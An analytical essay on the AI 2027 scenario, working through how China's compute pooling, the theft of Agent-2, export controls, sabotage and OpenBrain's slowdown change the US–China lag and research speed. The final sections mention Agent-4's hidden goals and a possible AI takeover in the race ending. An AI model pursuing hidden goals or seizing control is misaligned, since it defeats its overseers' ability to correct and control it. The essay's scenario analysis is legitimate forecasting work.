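| 50% | 3 to 1 | 5.3 to 1 |

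The discount matters mainly while China is the only country that has pooled its compute. After the American merger, both projects include many chips from other companies, so the discount reduces their compute by similar fractions.

Scattered chips may also be more useful during a takeoff than they are now. A large training run needs fast connections among many thousands of chips, but Dean expects training runs to take only 20% of the leading company's compute in late 2027, down from 40% in 2024. Experiments, synthetic data and AI researchers would take 63%. A project can split much of that work across sites, since many experiments are small and each copy of an AI can run at any site with enough chips for it.

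Security is harder to fix, because running experiments exposes a project's best ideas, and the weights of its best AI must be present wherever copies run. A government that quickly pooled scattered chips would have to leave many of them out, as China does in the story, or accept a greater risk of theft.

### From compute to research speed

In AI 2027, DeepCent progresses at half OpenBrain's pace in August 2027, "mainly due to the compute deficit". Its AI R&D progress multiplier is 10, while OpenBrain's is 25. By February 2028 in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain has about five times DeepCent's compute, but its multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150. OpenBrain's advantage in speed seems to shrink even though its advantage in compute has grown.

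Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in an appendix that each company's multiplier measures how much its AIs would speed up a project with OpenBrain's human staff and the compute OpenBrain would have if past trends continued. The multipliers therefore don't measure the projects' relative speeds.

DeepCent's multiplier of 10 therefore describes the quality of its AIs as if OpenBrain were using them, and leaves out DeepCent's shortage of chips. OpenBrain's multiplier of 200 similarly leaves out the extra chips from the merger. Without a fixed baseline, a company could raise its multiplier by dismissing staff its AIs had made obsolete. An influx of chips would also raise it, because AIs are better than people at using large amounts of compute.

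The August figures largely restate DeepCent's two-month lag. OpenBrain's own multiplier was 10 in June, exactly two months earlier.

To compare actual speeds, Kokotajlo and Lifland add the effect of compute, which they estimate from informal polls. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their current speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40% for leading AI developers, whose research depends more on compute. In a separate Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median respondent expected ten times as much compute to make research between 1.2 and 2 times as fast.

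If a tenth of the compute gives 40% of the speed, half gives about 76% and a fifth gives about 53%. The next table combines these figures with the multipliers and also shows the result if speed is proportional to compute.

| | August 2027 | February 2028, slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain's compute relative to DeepCent's | 2 times | 5 times |
| OpenBrain's and DeepCent's multipliers | 25 and 10 | 200 and 150 |
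| Ratio of the multipliers | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| OpenBrain's relative speed, using the poll-based estimate | 3.3 times | 2.5 times |
| OpenBrain's relative speed, if proportional to compute | 5 times | 6.7 times |

By the poll-based estimate, OpenBrain is 2.5 times as fast as DeepCent in February 2028, although its AIs are only a third better on this measure. For August, both methods put DeepCent well below half of OpenBrain's pace, the figure given in the story. That figure may be an average over the preceding months, when the two companies' AIs were closer in quality, or a rough guess.

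The polls probably understate the value of compute in a takeoff, because they describe human researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a company today giving its best team all its chips instead of a fifth. The team might go only 1.5 times as fast, since the chips would often wait while people wrote code. With a superhuman coder, the team could start each experiment soon after the last one finished and go about five times as fast. Chips pooled late in a takeoff could therefore add more speed than the same number pooled earlier.

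Faster researchers also run short of compute sooner. If everyone at OpenBrain thought 30 times as fast, they would have only a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that research would go about seven times as fast. (Their formula actually gives nearly eight.)

Economists have not settled how far extra researchers can make up for scarce chips. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports opposite results from two models. In its baseline model, research labour can easily replace compute. In the other, which accounts for the growing demands of experiments at the scale of the largest AI systems, extra labour helps little without extra compute.

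Pooling would help in both cases, because AIs that do research also run on chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments and compute for running AIs as separate possible bottlenecks, and a merged project gets more of both. Its research might still speed up by less than its compute grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) allows for parallel researchers duplicating one another's work, so that doubling research effort produces less than twice the progress. That model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments.

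Whether limited compute would slow AI research affects the size of the US–China gap as well as the speed of takeoff. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the scenario's case against such a slowdown is that smarter researchers use compute more efficiently. Sceptics answer that researchers need compute to discover the more efficient methods. If the sceptics are right, takeoff would be slower in both countries, but the gap between them would depend more on the ratio of their compute, so pooling would matter more.

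### The lead in months and in progress

DeepCent's lag falls from six months in mid-2026 to two in August 2027, but a month represents much more progress in late 2027 than in 2026.

OpenBrain's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 during the two months of the August lag, so the table converts each lag to a range, using the multipliers at its start and end. The usual conversion uses only the multiplier of 25, which makes the August lag equal to 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress.

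| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier during the lag | Ordinary algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 6 months | About 1.5 | 9 months |
| August 2027 | 2 months | 10 to 25 | 1.7–4.2 years |
| November 2027, race ending | 3 months | 25 to 250 | 6–63 years |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | – | None |

Even the low estimate of the gap in August is more than twice the gap in mid-2026, although the lag is only a third as long. China's leaders can therefore have more reason to worry even when China trails OpenBrain by less time.

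The same effect makes a very short lead important in February 2028. OpenBrain's AI in January roughly matches Agent-4, which has a multiplier of 70, and by February the multiplier is 200. At that rate, going from DeepCent's 150 to OpenBrain's 200 takes about eight days. About four years of ordinary algorithmic progress happens in those eight days, as much as the high estimate for the two-month lag in August.

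A gap of several ordinary years may not mean a large gap in ability. *AI 2027* notes that AI research would eventually reach diminishing returns and physical limits. If human researchers would reach those limits in five to ten years, a project with a multiplier of 100 would reach them in 18 to 37 days. A rival a month or two behind could reach the same limits soon afterwards, closing the gap in algorithms. The conversion also leaves out progress from growing compute. With that included, OpenBrain's total progress over two months at a multiplier of 25 would be about 26 ordinary months.

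The early multipliers are also uncertain. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the AI Futures Project predicted smaller speed-ups before the full automation of coding than it had in the scenario, which would reduce the progress that each month of lag represents. However, Lifland and colleagues' November 2026 estimate for Anthropic was ahead of the scenario, which suggests larger speed-ups.

### Pooling, theft and export controls

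DeepCent's lag shrinks when it steals Agent-2 in February 2027, and again when OpenBrain slows down in late 2027. The lag grows between those events, even though China has pooled most of its compute. Pooling makes DeepCent fall behind more slowly, but a project that follows the same path with half the compute can't catch up.

The story's dates allow a rough estimate of how much pooling helps. Suppose the theft brings DeepCent level with OpenBrain at the start of February. DeepCent then falls two months behind over the next six months and, in the race ending, another month behind between August and November. In both periods the lag grows by a third of a month each month, so DeepCent takes a month to repeat what OpenBrain did in about 20 days.

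This implies that half the compute gives two thirds of the speed when both projects have equally good AIs. The result lies between the poll-based estimate of 76% and the 50% that strict proportion would give. If each further halving of compute also cuts speed by a third, the August lag follows from a simple formula:

**lag in August = lag in February + 6 months × (1 − DeepCent's relative speed)**

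The table applies it to several changes in the story, with results rounded to the nearest half month. The cases without theft assume that DeepCent is still six months behind in February.

| Change to the story | OpenBrain's compute relative to its largest Chinese rival's | Chinese project's relative speed | Lag in August 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 times | 67% | 2 months |
| China doesn't pool | 6 times | 35% | 4 months |
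| China has 5% of world compute and pools it | 4 times | 44% | 3.5 months |
| The US merges its projects in February | 5 times | 39% | 3.5 months |
| China pools but doesn't steal Agent-2 | 2 times | 67% | 8 months |
| China neither pools nor steals Agent-2 | 6 times | 35% | 10 months |

Pooling reduces the lag by about two months, and the theft reduces it by six. The pooling estimate changes little with the speed rule, from 1.6 months with the poll-based figures to two months if speed is proportional to compute.

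Pooling could help China more than this, because the calculation leaves out the researchers, data and algorithms that its companies also share. The theft could also help more, because Agent-2 helps DeepCent solve its hardware problems and a remaining spy passes on algorithmic secrets for months afterwards. Without that help, DeepCent would probably have repeated OpenBrain's work more slowly.

Stealing a better AI can speed up research more than adding chips because the quality of researchers matters so much. Kokotajlo and Lifland asked eight current or former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind how many times as fast a company's research would go, with the same compute, if its researchers were all as good as its best instead of all average for the company. The median answer was 6.25. By contrast, the speed rule implies that tripling DeepCent's compute through pooling makes it about 1.9 times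 as fast.

America's defence officials think a six-month lead could be decisive. In the calculation, the US lead exceeds six months only in the cases without the theft. Removing only Chinese pooling leaves the lead at four months.

Export controls affect the gap by limiting how much compute China has to pool. Halving China's share from 10% to 5% adds about a month and a half to the August lag, nearly as much as preventing pooling does. If weaker controls had let China reach 20%, a fully pooled DeepCent would have matched OpenBrain's compute and, under the same rule, stayed level with it after the theft. The stricter controls of August 2027 come too late to explain that month's lag, but they are one reason the lag is projected to grow.

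### The slowdown and sabotage

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which lowers its research multiplier from 70 to 20, a loss of more than two thirds of its speed. Under the rule above, the extra compute from the merger makes research about 1.7 times as fast, equivalent to raising Safer-1's multiplier to 34, still less than half of Agent-4's. Even if speed were proportional to compute, the equivalent multiplier would be only 50.

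The merger therefore can't undo the slowdown right away, but it lets OpenBrain use a weaker AI without falling steadily behind and gives it more compute to develop better ones.

Sabotage also helps OpenBrain. American cyberattacks, and China's precautions against them, slow DeepCent by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% in February 2028. For example, DeepCent has to check its training data many times in case attackers have corrupted it. A 40% slowdown increases OpenBrain's relative speed by a factor of 1.67, almost exactly as much as the merger does under the same rule. Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain too, but by less.

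The effects of sabotage and pooling overlap. The zone at Tianwan protects DeepCent from serious damage when America first attacks in February 2027. Later, DeepCent has to add checks because of the danger of a single point of failure, and these slow its work. A larger and more capable American project can use hundreds of thousands of AI agents to plan attacks on China's chip deliveries, power supply and staff, so some of the 40% comes from the merger.

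With five times the compute and a sabotaged rival, OpenBrain should pull ahead quickly. If the two projects were level at the start of December, the speed rule would give OpenBrain a lead of about a month and a half by February, but the multipliers imply only about eight days. The story doesn't explain the difference, but OpenBrain limits itself to AIs it can understand and check, while DeepCent adopts a safety method partly because it won't slow the project down. OpenBrain's security measures also take time. If those are the reasons, these precautions offset most of the advantage from the merger.

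### What would remain without pooling

Without Chinese pooling, America would still win the technical race in AI 2027's race ending, but by a wider margin. China's lag would grow from four months in August to about six in November, compared with three in the story. The AI takeover would still be possible, because it results from Agent-4's hidden goals and OpenBrain's decision to keep using Agent-4.

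The committee might have decided differently with a larger lead, though. In October 2027, the people who want to keep using Agent-4 argue that DeepCent is only two months behind and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. If the lead had been four or five months, OpenBrain could have stopped using Agent-4 and perhaps still been two or three months ahead in December, so the committee would have had less reason to take the risk.

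China's pooling also gives the President more reason to merge the American companies, because it helps make the US lead short enough for a slowdown to erase. The theft shortens the lead more. Without either, DeepCent would be about ten months behind in August, and OpenBrain could spend several months on safety without losing its lead.

If China pooled its compute and OpenBrain slowed down without a merger, the outcome would be harder to predict. OpenBrain would still have twice DeepCent's compute, enough to pull ahead slowly if their AIs were equally good and safety work didn't slow OpenBrain down. But safety work in the story seems to use up most of a fivefold advantage, so a twofold advantage might not be enough to keep up.
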